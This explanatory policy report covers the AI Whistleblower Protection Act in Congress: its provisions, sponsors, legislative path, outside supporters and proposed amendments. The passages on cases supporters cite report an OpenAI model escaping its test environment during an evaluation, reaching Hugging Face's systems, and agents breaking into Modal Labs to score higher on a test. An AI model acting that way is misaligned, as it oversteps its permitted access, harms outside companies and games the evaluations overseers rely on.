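# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress: supporters, opponents and chances of passage

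## What would the bill do, and what must happen for it to become law?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would forbid employers to fire, demote or otherwise punish people who report certain dangers, security lapses and violations of federal law involving artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House the same day. Neither bill had advanced by August 3, 2026, when the law firm Steptoe last updated its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists both as "Introduced". On August 20, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) still treated the bill as pending in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and asked Congress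 to improve it.

### What the bill would do

The Senate text, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum company size and is not limited to AI developers, so it would cover a bank or hospital that uses AI as well as OpenAI or Google.

The bill would protect workers who report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not involve a violation of law. Workers would only need to reasonably believe what they report, so they would be protected even if they turned out to be mistaken.

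The bill would cover reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also cover reports within the company to a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem, but not reports to the press.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' fees. Workers could not sign these rights away in a contract, and employers could not use an arbitration clause to block the complaint or the lawsuit.

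The bill would protect employees who report lawful but dangerous conduct, which existing law mostly does not. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government agency, it would be unclear whether the law protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers such dangers, but only when government employees report them. Private-sector laws generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegality.

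Workers would be better protected under the bill, though perhaps less securely than its sponsors intend. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law. They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief about both. But an engineer who has just found a serious flaw may have no idea whether management is dealing with it, and so may lack grounds for the second belief.

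Gitau and colleagues also point out that the definition of a covered worker leaves some people out. Researchers at independent testing organizations often examine a new model in partnership with its developer, but the developer does not pay them. Because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, these researchers would have no claim against a developer they reported.

Under the bill, a worker would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing. For that complaint, the bill borrows the procedure of the airline whistleblower law of 2000, which allows 90 days, so a worker who waited a year would probably have lost the case already. The lawsuit has separate limits of six years from the retaliation or three from learning the facts, with an outer limit of ten. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, gives workers up to ten years to bring a claim,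 but that limit does not cover the complaint. The airline law also supplies a burden of proof that favors workers. The worker has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

### Where it came from

The bill grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws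 did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Grassley's office also obtained a letter from whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2024 to ask about the agreements, and introduced the bill nine months later.

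### Committee

Each chamber first refers a new bill to a committee. The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House referred H.R. 3460 to its Committee on Education and Workforce. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he cannot schedule the bill himself.

The next step is a markup, a meeting where committee members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A simple majority can send it on, but the chair decides which bills get a markup, and most never do. LegisLetter's page for S. 1792, updated in June 2026, lists no action after the referral.

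A bill can reach the floor without a committee's approval. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force a vote on bringing it to the floor. In the Senate, a senator can place a newly introduced bill directly on the calendar, where the majority leader can call it up. Both are uncommon for a bill of this size, because the leaders who control floor time usually prefer to work through committee chairs.

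### The Senate floor

The Senate passes a bill by a simple majority, which is 51 votes if all 100 senators take part, or 50 plus the vice president's. Getting to that vote is harder because debate has no time limit unless 60 senators, three-fifths of the whole Senate, vote to end it, even if some senators are absent.

BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists seven Senate sponsors: three Republicans (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri) and four Democrats (Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who joined after the introduction). Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. The 2024 election gave Republicans 53 seats and Democrats and their independent allies 47. If all 47 voted to end debate, 13 Republicans would have to join them, ten more than now sponsor the bill.

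The bill could win more Senate votes than its seven sponsors, because senators regularly vote for bills they didn't sponsor and few would want to explain a vote against whistleblowers. But nobody has yet shown that it has 60 votes.

Ending debate also takes time. The vote comes on the second day of session after senators file the motion, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. An opponent can insist on this sequence twice, once on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. That can take a week or more of floor time, which a majority leader would normally rather spend on nominations and spending bills.

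The Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and if nobody objects, it passes in a minute or two. Party leaders check with every office beforehand. A single objection blocks the request, even if the other 99 senators support the bill. The objector may dislike the bill, want its wording changed, or be using it as leverage on an unrelated matter. The bill can still pass after an objection, but its sponsors then need 60 votes and a week of floor time.

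### The House floor

In the House, the Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders control, ordinarily sets the terms of debate before a bill reaches a vote. The bill then needs a simple majority to pass, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote. For bills with broad support, the leaders use a faster procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. If all 435 members vote, a bill needs 290 votes under this procedure, so 146 opponents can defeat it.

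*AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, a page from the American Institute of Physics, lists one Republican and six Democratic cosponsors for H.R. 3460. With Obernolte, its sponsor, the bill has eight declared supporters, 282 short of 290. The 2024 election produced a House of 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 75 Republican votes to reach 290.

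Whistleblower bills can come up under suspension of the rules. In the Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, moves to suspend the rules and pass H.R. 5578, a bill to protect contractors when a federal employee orders a reprisal against them. House leaders decide which bills come up this way and rarely schedule one they expect to fail.

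### One text, one signature

To become law, a single bill must pass both chambers. The anti-retaliation sections of H.R. 3460 and S. 1792 match, but if each chamber passed only its own bill, one chamber would still have to pass the other's. If amendments had made the texts differ, the chambers would have to settle the differences and vote again.

Sponsors can avoid much of this by attaching a bill to a vehicle, a larger bill that is likely to pass anyway. The usual choice is the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The version for fiscal year 2026 included local law enforcement bills, protections for retired Supreme Court justices and authority to counter drones, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Secures Judiciary Committee Priorities in FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Senate passed it 77 to 20, so support for the defense bill supplied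 the 60 votes that each of those measures would have needed on its own. However, the small group of negotiators who write the final text can drop a provision without any senator having to vote against it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical whistleblower language as an amendment to the new defense bill.

Once both chambers agree, the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance means 67 senators and 290 representatives. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime and left no way to return it. In that case the bill dies, which is a risk for any bill that Congress passes in the last days of December.

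The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers dies with it. Sponsors who want to try again must reintroduce the bill in the new Congress under a new number, gather cosponsors again and wait for another committee referral. As of early December 2026, about four weeks remain, holidays included, in the lame-duck session, the period between the November election and the new Congress. Two committee markups, a contested Senate debate and a House vote would hardly fit into that time, even if the leaders of both chambers wanted them to. The bill could still pass in time by unanimous consent in the Senate and suspension of the rules in the House, or as part of other legislation already close to a final vote.

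## Why do members of both parties sponsor it?

Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the bill when it was introduced. The Senate sponsors were Republicans Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley and Democrats Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz. The House sponsors were Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The eight disagree about much of AI policy, including whether federal law should override state AI laws, and they sponsored the bill for different reasons.

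### The senators

Grassley has written whistleblower laws for forty years. He sponsored the 1986 amendments that revived the False Claims Act, which gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. He helped write the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 for federal employees, and in 2002 he worked with Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, on protections for employees of publicly traded companies. The AI bill extends that work to a new industry. Luskin points out that Congress has repeatedly passed whistleblower laws for single sectors, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines.

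In a June 2025 interview with A Starting Point, a website where politicians set out their positions, Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose things that "aren't right". He said nondisclosure agreements kept such people from talking to Congress, according to excerpts in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI*, and called those agreements a violation of free speech. That legal claim is doubtful because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, but the free-speech argument gives conservatives their own reason to support the bill.

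Grassley also answered an objection that other Republicans might raise, that the bill is anti-business. He described himself as pro-business and said the bill was consistent with that, because government is "legitimately a referee within the free enterprise system". He said companies would keep their right to confidentiality and the bill would only let people who see wrongdoing speak up without punishment.

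Coons began from a different complaint, saying in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do. He had earlier tried to address this with the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make large social media companies open some of their data to outside researchers. Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate committee now holding the whistleblower bill, cosponsored the 2023 version of that bill. The whistleblower bill is much milder because the public would learn something only if an employee chose to come forward, while the older bill would compel companies to disclose information even if no one inside objected.

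The announcement quotes no senators besides Grassley and Coons, so the records of the other four are the best guide to their motives.

Hawley has fought large technology companies since 2017, when he opened an investigation of Google as Missouri's attorney general. In September 2024 he was the senior Republican at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing where William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified about safety at AI companies. In April 2025, five weeks before the bill was introduced, he chaired a hearing with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had just obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting her memoir. The bill's limits on arbitration would help workers in retaliation cases, but it would not protect a memoir.

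Hawley would also go much further than this bill. On September 29, 2025, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make AI developers liable for harm to businesses and consumers and create a federal right to sue (Congressional Record, 2025).

Blackburn, who has worked mainly on children's safety online, has seen how useful an insider's documents can be. In October 2021 she was the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that heard Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had copied the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Four months later, Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. In September 2025 she chaired a hearing at which two former Meta researchers accused the company of suppressing research on children's safety in virtual reality.

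Klobuchar approaches the industry through competition law. She and Grassley wrote the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of rivals. She had also already worked on AI with most of the other sponsors. She joined Hawley and Coons on a 2023 bill against deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and Coons and Blackburn on the NO FAKES Act, which would let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness. Grassley did not have to build an entirely new coalition, because several of these senators already regularly signed one another's technology bills.

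Schatz had the most direct connection to the dispute at OpenAI. In July 2024 he and four other senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety commitments and its treatment of employees who raise concerns, and asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. Grassley sent a letter on the same subject about ten days later. Schatz and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had also introduced a bill to require labels on AI-generated content.

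### The House members

Obernolte and Lieu led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which published its report in December 2024. Both know the technology better than most of their colleagues. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and ran a video game company, and Lieu studied computer science before serving as an Air Force lawyer.

Obernolte argued for the bill on security grounds. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, he said that protecting people who report AI vulnerabilities "isn't just about workplace fairness – it's a matter of national security". This fits the part of the bill that covers security lapses. If a company stores its most capable model carelessly, a foreign government might quickly steal technology that cost billions of dollars to develop. The engineers who run the servers would probably notice the weakness long before any official did.

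Lieu has treated whistleblower protection as something Congress can agree on now. On April 27, 2026, he and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Lieu included whistleblower provisions in it. He told CNBC, in an interview his office republished, that the broader bill is "not designed to be controversial". The bill leaves out the questions that divide members most, including preemption and mandatory testing.

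### Who has joined since

Slotkin and six representatives have signed on since the Act was introduced. U.S. Congress records give the date for Slotkin, and the U.S. Congress entry for H.R. 3460 gives the dates for the first three representatives. The Congressional Record (2026) gives the date for Levin. BillTrack50 also lists Foushee and Harder, who joined after the first three.

| Member | Chamber | Party and state | Joined |
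|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar | House | Republican, Michigan | June 5, 2025 |
| Josh Gottheimer | House | Democrat, New Jersey | August 8, 2025 |
| Elissa Slotkin | Senate | Democrat, Michigan | October 8, 2025 |
| Eugene Vindman | House | Democrat, Virginia | October 17, 2025 |
| Mike Levin | House | Democrat, California | January 6, 2026 |
| Valerie Foushee | House | Democrat, North Carolina | After October 17, 2025 |
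| Josh Harder | House | Democrat, California | After October 17, 2025 |

Several of the newcomers have worked on national security. Moolenaar leads the House select committee on competition with China, and Slotkin was a CIA analyst and Pentagon official. Vindman was an Army lawyer at the White House who lost his post after raising concerns internally about President Trump's 2019 call with Ukraine's president. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that officials had probably retaliated against him.

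The bill now has fifteen sponsors across the two chambers, five Republicans and ten Democrats. The original sponsors were evenly split between the parties. Moolenaar, who joined three weeks after the introduction, is the only Republican added since, and every sponsor added after him has been a Democrat. The shortage of new Republican sponsors is a worse sign for the bill than the small total, because Republicans control both chambers.

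### Why they can agree

The sponsors have different but overlapping reasons for supporting the bill. Grassley wants Congress to hear from insiders so that it can oversee an industry that changes too fast for hearings and reports to keep up. Obernolte and Moolenaar have reason to worry about foreign theft. Coons talks about danger to the public, while Hawley and Blackburn have spent years accusing large companies of hiding what they know. Labor-minded members can also support the bill as a worker protection.

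A member who cares only about China can support the bill because it covers theft, while one who cares about unsafe products can support it because it covers danger to the public. Neither has to accept the other's view of what is wrong with the AI industry.

More importantly, the bill would not regulate how companies build AI. It would not require a developer to test a model, obtain a license, publish a safety plan or delay a release. A company that never punished a whistleblower would owe nothing under it, although a careful employer would probably rewrite some contracts and train its managers. The bill would not need a new agency either, because the Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints under many other laws. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, calls such whistleblower protections "minimally burdensome, easy to implement and enforce".

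The bill lets members put off their argument over how strictly to regulate AI companies. A member who thinks regulation would slow American companies can see whistleblowers as a less burdensome substitute, since the government would hear about serious problems without inspecting every company. One who wants strict rules can expect the same reports to provide evidence for them. Both may be right, and they can support the bill without agreeing on what Congress should do with the reports.

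Bills that cover more issues tend to attract fewer supporters from the other party. Hansen notes that Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, put some whistleblower protections in his AI Civil Rights Act in 2024. That bill would also have regulated the use of algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a Republican who liked the whistleblower protections would have had to accept the regulation too. The bill died in committee, though this proves little because most bills do, whatever they contain.

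However, the bill could indirectly create some standards. When a worker reports a poor response to a danger that breaks no law, the Labor Department or a jury may have to decide whether the worker could reasonably think the response inadequate. After enough cases, companies might treat those decisions as a rough guide to handling risks. Grassley's comparison with a referee works well for reports of lawbreaking but less well for these cases, because a referee enforces rules that the players already know. Republicans who oppose any regulation of AI could object to this part of the bill while accepting the rest.

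### How deep the support goes

The bill has a reasonable number of cosponsors for the Senate but few for the House. LegisLetter's *AI Regulation* lists seven Senate cosponsors and 28 House cosponsors for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies test high-stakes algorithms for bias. The whistleblower bill has six in the Senate and seven in the House. Some other House bills have fewer, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act with three and the AI Accountability Act with one.

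These are imperfect comparisons, because the Algorithmic Accountability Act draws its support from Democrats. A better one is the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which also reached the House on May 15, 2025, and would require makers of advanced AI chips to help the government detect smuggling. LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB3447* lists 14 cosponsors, seven from each party, in addition to its Republican sponsor. It had all 14 by August 2025, when the whistleblower bill, H.R. 3460, had three. Five of the whistleblower bill's eight House supporters are on that list: Obernolte, Lieu, Moolenaar, Gottheimer and Harder. Five other House Republicans cosponsored the chip bill in its first three months but have not joined the whistleblower bill, so there were more Republicans willing to support a bipartisan AI bill with a security argument than the whistleblower bill has attracted.

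But a few cosponsors whom the committee chair wants to help can do more for a bill than a hundred from the minority party. Among the employment bills LegisLetter tracks in the House committee that holds H.R. 3460, those with the most cosponsors are not the ones that have advanced. The Raise the Wage Act has 169 cosponsors and has had no action since its referral in April 2025. Two bills on worker classification by Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, have 23 and 31 cosponsors and reached the House calendar in February 2026.

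Only one of the 23 members of the Senate committee that received the whistleblower bill, Hawley, had cosponsored it when LegisLetter updated its count in June 2026. This probably reflects how Grassley assembled the original group. Five of the six original Senate sponsors, including Hawley, sit on the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs and where they had held hearings on technology companies together. But the Senate treated the bill as a labor measure and sent it to a committee where most of them have no vote. By the June update, LegisLetter had also recorded no floor debate on the bill, and no new Senate cosponsor in the 258 days since Slotkin joined.

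Some sponsors have nevertheless worked for the bill. Besides giving the June 2025 interview, Grassley promoted a letter from outside groups in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, he and Coons proposed nearly the same language as an amendment to the defense bill. That is stronger evidence of commitment than a press release, because they had to redraft the proposal for a bill likely to pass and ask another committee's leaders to include it. Lieu and Obernolte likewise put whistleblower provisions in their wider AI bill instead of waiting for H.R. 3460 to move out of committee.

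Those four account for nearly all the visible effort. Hawley and Blackburn have held hearings with whistleblowers from Meta, which helps the general cause, but the hearings were about social media and did not advance this bill. The remaining sponsors have mostly just added their names. If Grassley wants a committee vote, it would help most to recruit Republicans on Cassidy's committee, eleven of whose twelve Republicans had not cosponsored the bill as of June 2026.

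## Which groups outside Congress support it, and why?

On June 10, 2025, less than four weeks after Grassley introduced the bill, 22 advocacy groups wrote to ask Cassidy to make its passage a priority. They chose him because he chairs the committee with jurisdiction over the bill and so decides whether it gets a markup. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted his committee's jurisdiction when it publicized the letter.

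The groups argued that employees have been the first to warn about new technology more often than regulators have, and that much of what employees exposed was dangerous but not yet illegal. They added that fear of retaliation may keep AI workers quiet and that Congress needs insiders' help to oversee the industry. The letter contains nothing about double back pay, arbitration or the Labor Department, which probably made it easier for such different groups to sign.

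| Kind of group | Signers |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower support | Government Accountability Project, National Whistleblower Center, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
| AI safety | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Labor | CoFund, National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Youth | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
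| Consumer, civil liberties and technology policy | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Social conservative | National Decency Coalition |

Only one of the 22 is recognizably conservative. That is a weakness for a bill that most needs new Republican support.

### Whistleblower organizations

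Whistleblower organizations, which know this area of law best, support the bill because they want AI workers to have their own whistleblower law, as nuclear and airline workers already do. Smulison reports in *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the National Whistleblower Center worked with Grassley to draft the bill.

The center has also made a national security argument, the one most likely to appeal to Republicans. *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* (Schweller, 2025) quotes Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who chairs the center's board, condemning companies that rush unsafe technology to market "at the expense of national security". The National Whistleblower Center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* warns that foreign adversaries could steal the technology and terrorists could use it.

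The center runs a web page where supporters can write to Congress. In 2026 it also began asking members where they stand on the bill and publishing who has replied. This could help, because a member who has never had to take a position can let a bill sit in committee without consequence. But the center's closest ally in Congress, Grassley, already supports the bill.

Psst.org and The Signals Network work directly with technology employees who are deciding whether to speak up, so they can help Congress find witnesses. The Anti-Fraud Coalition represents lawyers who bring whistleblower cases. Luskin points out that the bill offers no cash awards, so it might bring those lawyers some work, but less than the laws that pay whistleblowers a share of the money recovered.

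In a letter on December 2, 2025, all five organizations told the leaders of both chambers that they strongly supported the bill but opposed any deal that would trade it for preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law. Five other organizations and seven individuals also signed the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The individuals included Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

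They argued that whistleblowers need AI laws whose violations they can report. This is a good argument for keeping the state laws, some of which also protect whistleblowers, but a weaker one about the bill, which covers reports of federal violations and serious dangers. Preempting state laws would not remove either ground for reporting, so a worker would have the same rights under the bill whether or not California's AI laws survived.

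### AI safety groups

AI safety groups want the government to learn about dangerous models before they cause harm, and often only a developer's staff can see the problem in time. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called whistleblowers "an early warning alarm system for AI risks", according to MacKenzie in *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill*. Carson's group, Encode and the Center for AI Policy were among six organizations that endorsed the bill when Senator Chris Coons's office announced it, though the Center for AI Policy did not sign the letter to Cassidy.

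These groups can explain the technology to congressional staff and answer technical objections. One objection is that whistleblowers would give away trade secrets. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), which had the Center for AI Policy and Psst.org among its publishers, argues that a worker can often describe a danger without revealing how a model was built, and that one who needs confidential evidence can give it to the government alone. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects confidential disclosures to officials made to report a suspected violation of law. It helps less when a worker reports a danger that breaks no law, which is the main case the bill is meant to cover.

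Wilson and colleagues also cite the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower who waited nearly four years for the Labor Department to finish investigating his retaliation complaint. The bill would let workers facing a similar delay go to court after 180 days.

### Labor, youth and technology policy groups

The remaining signers are less involved in whistleblower law. Labor groups can support the bill as a protection against unfair dismissal. Youth groups, several of which grew out of campaigns about social media, have seen how much Frances Haugen's documents helped their cause. Groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology want more openness from technology companies.

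Support outside Congress is broad but probably not intense. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, did not sign the letter to Cassidy. In its October 2025 statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence*, it called for whistleblower protections for workers who report harms from AI but did not mention the bill. The following spring, it joined about 40 organizations, including five signers of the letter to Cassidy, in a letter to Congress, published as the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The organizations asked that federal AI law be a minimum that states could build on, but did not mention whistleblowers.

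Unions and labor groups are closest to Democrats, yet none of the eleven Democrats and independents on Cassidy's committee had cosponsored the bill by June 2026. Recruiting those members as cosponsors is the most obvious step these groups have not taken, though it would not give Cassidy a reason to act that appeals to Republicans.

Some signers also disagree with the bill's House sponsor, Obernolte, on other issues. In June 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published surveys from the districts of Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as part of a campaign against their proposal to block state laws on AI model development. The group can still support Obernolte's whistleblower bill, but it is in a weak position to ask him for favors.

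### The cases supporters cite

Supporters have newer examples than the dispute over OpenAI's contracts. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

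The public evidence does not settle who is right. Under the bill, she could have asked the Labor Department, and later perhaps a jury, to decide. She would have had to show that she reasonably believed the launch posed a substantial danger that the company was not properly addressing.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and that its agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

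The escape is strong evidence that AI can create serious dangers that employees might notice first. It is not evidence of retaliation, because nobody has shown that an employee foresaw it and kept quiet or was punished for warning about it. The firing is closer to the problem the bill addresses, but the facts are disputed.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group, want Congress to pass the bill but would prefer a stronger version. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the two organizations, propose rewording the clause on a company's response to danger and covering outside testers. They also propose a longer list of other changes. Some of these would help workers and raise little political opposition, while others could turn companies against the bill.

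Under the bill's current text, a company that retaliates pays only what it owes the worker, and a rich developer might be willing to pay that to keep workers quiet. Gitau and colleagues would also let the Labor Department fine an organization up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is up to $50 million for an AI company with $5 billion in revenue.

But the bill also covers employers that merely use AI. A retailer with $500 billion in sales could face a fine of up to $5 billion for one firing, even if the AI was a customer service chatbot. The department could impose a much smaller fine, but the maximum alone would give large companies outside the AI industry a reason to lobby against a bill they can now ignore.

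They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers involved, with up to a year in prison. The maximum would rise to five years if the worker had reported a substantial danger to public health, safety or national security. The bill was written largely to protect such reports, so the higher maximum could often apply.

These penalties would probably lose the bill more support than any other change. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) observes in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that AI whistleblower laws have proved less controversial than expected, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. The low cost of complying is probably a large part of the reason. The penalties would also make Grassley's claim that the bill is consistent with being pro-business harder to defend. Limiting the fines to large AI developers would remove the retailers' objection,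 though not the developers'.

One part of the bill protects workers who report violations of federal law, but Congress has passed few laws on AI and the states have passed many. An engineer who reported that a company was breaking California's rules on safety plans would have no claim under that part of the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose covering violations of state AI laws and protecting reports to state regulators and attorneys general.

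This change would impose no new safety rules on companies, so business might object to it less than to the fines. Republicans who want to override state AI laws would object more, because a federal law would then help states enforce them. The two aims are legally compatible, since no one can violate a state law that Congress has overridden. But a sponsor would have to explain that to colleagues who can now consider the bill without thinking about state law.

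The proposed amendment would protect workers who go public after other channels fail, or when the danger is serious and imminent. In their December 2025 letter, the whistleblower groups gave as a prime example the leak of Meta's internal rules allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. That leak went to the media, so the bill would not protect it. But protecting public disclosures would weaken the best answer to the worry about trade secrets, which is that the information would go only to officials. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz helped write both that answer and the amendment.

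Other changes should be easier to accept. Gitau and colleagues would have the bill state that compensation includes equity, because courts disagree about whether shares that an employee has not fully earned count. Senior AI researchers often hold much of their wealth in company stock, so double back pay may replace only a small part of what they lose. Gitau and colleagues would also ban retaliation through a worker's immigration status, which matters in an industry that employs many people on visas.

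### What AI employees have asked for

AI employees asked for protection most directly in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Wilson and colleagues also quote an anonymous survey. One employee expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another knew of no government reporting channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. A few comments cannot show how common these fears are, but they suggest that the bill would help only if workers knew about it. Wilson and colleagues want the law to require companies to tell workers about it.

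The largest recent letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development if necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The text, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention whistleblowers.

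The bill's supporters therefore cannot count those employees as endorsers, but the omission doesn't mean the employees oppose it, because the organizers kept the request narrow so that people with different views could sign. Unlike in 2024, most signers had little reason to fear their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort* reports that Encode also supported the initiative. Encode could ask the same employees to support the whistleblower bill. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes another large employee letter in 2026, which urged Google and OpenAI to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI.

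### Public opinion

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, 70 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported whistleblower protections for AI company employees (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The difference between the parties is too small to be meaningful in a poll of that size.

The institute advocates a more cautious approach to AI, as TIME has noted, so it is not a neutral pollster. Its respondents also supported nearly every safety measure it asked about. Among the eight it highlights for Republicans, whistleblower protections ranked sixth, below mandatory safety testing and export controls. These results seem to reflect general approval of AI safeguards more than demand for this bill in particular. The poll also gives the whistleblower groups some support for refusing to accept preemption in exchange for the bill, because only 16 percent of all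 voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

The National Whistleblower Center relies on a Marist poll in which 81 percent of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger protections for employees who report corporate fraud. Marist conducted the interviews in September 2020, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results*. That was more than four years before the bill existed, and the poll asked about whistleblowers in general. In the same poll, 44 percent said they would be more likely to support a congressional candidate who backed stronger protections. But few candidates would openly oppose such protections, so voters will rarely get to choose on that basis.

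## Where do AI companies and business groups stand?

No major AI company is known to have taken a public position on the bill. That includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. None of them signed the June 2025 letter asking Cassidy to move the bill.

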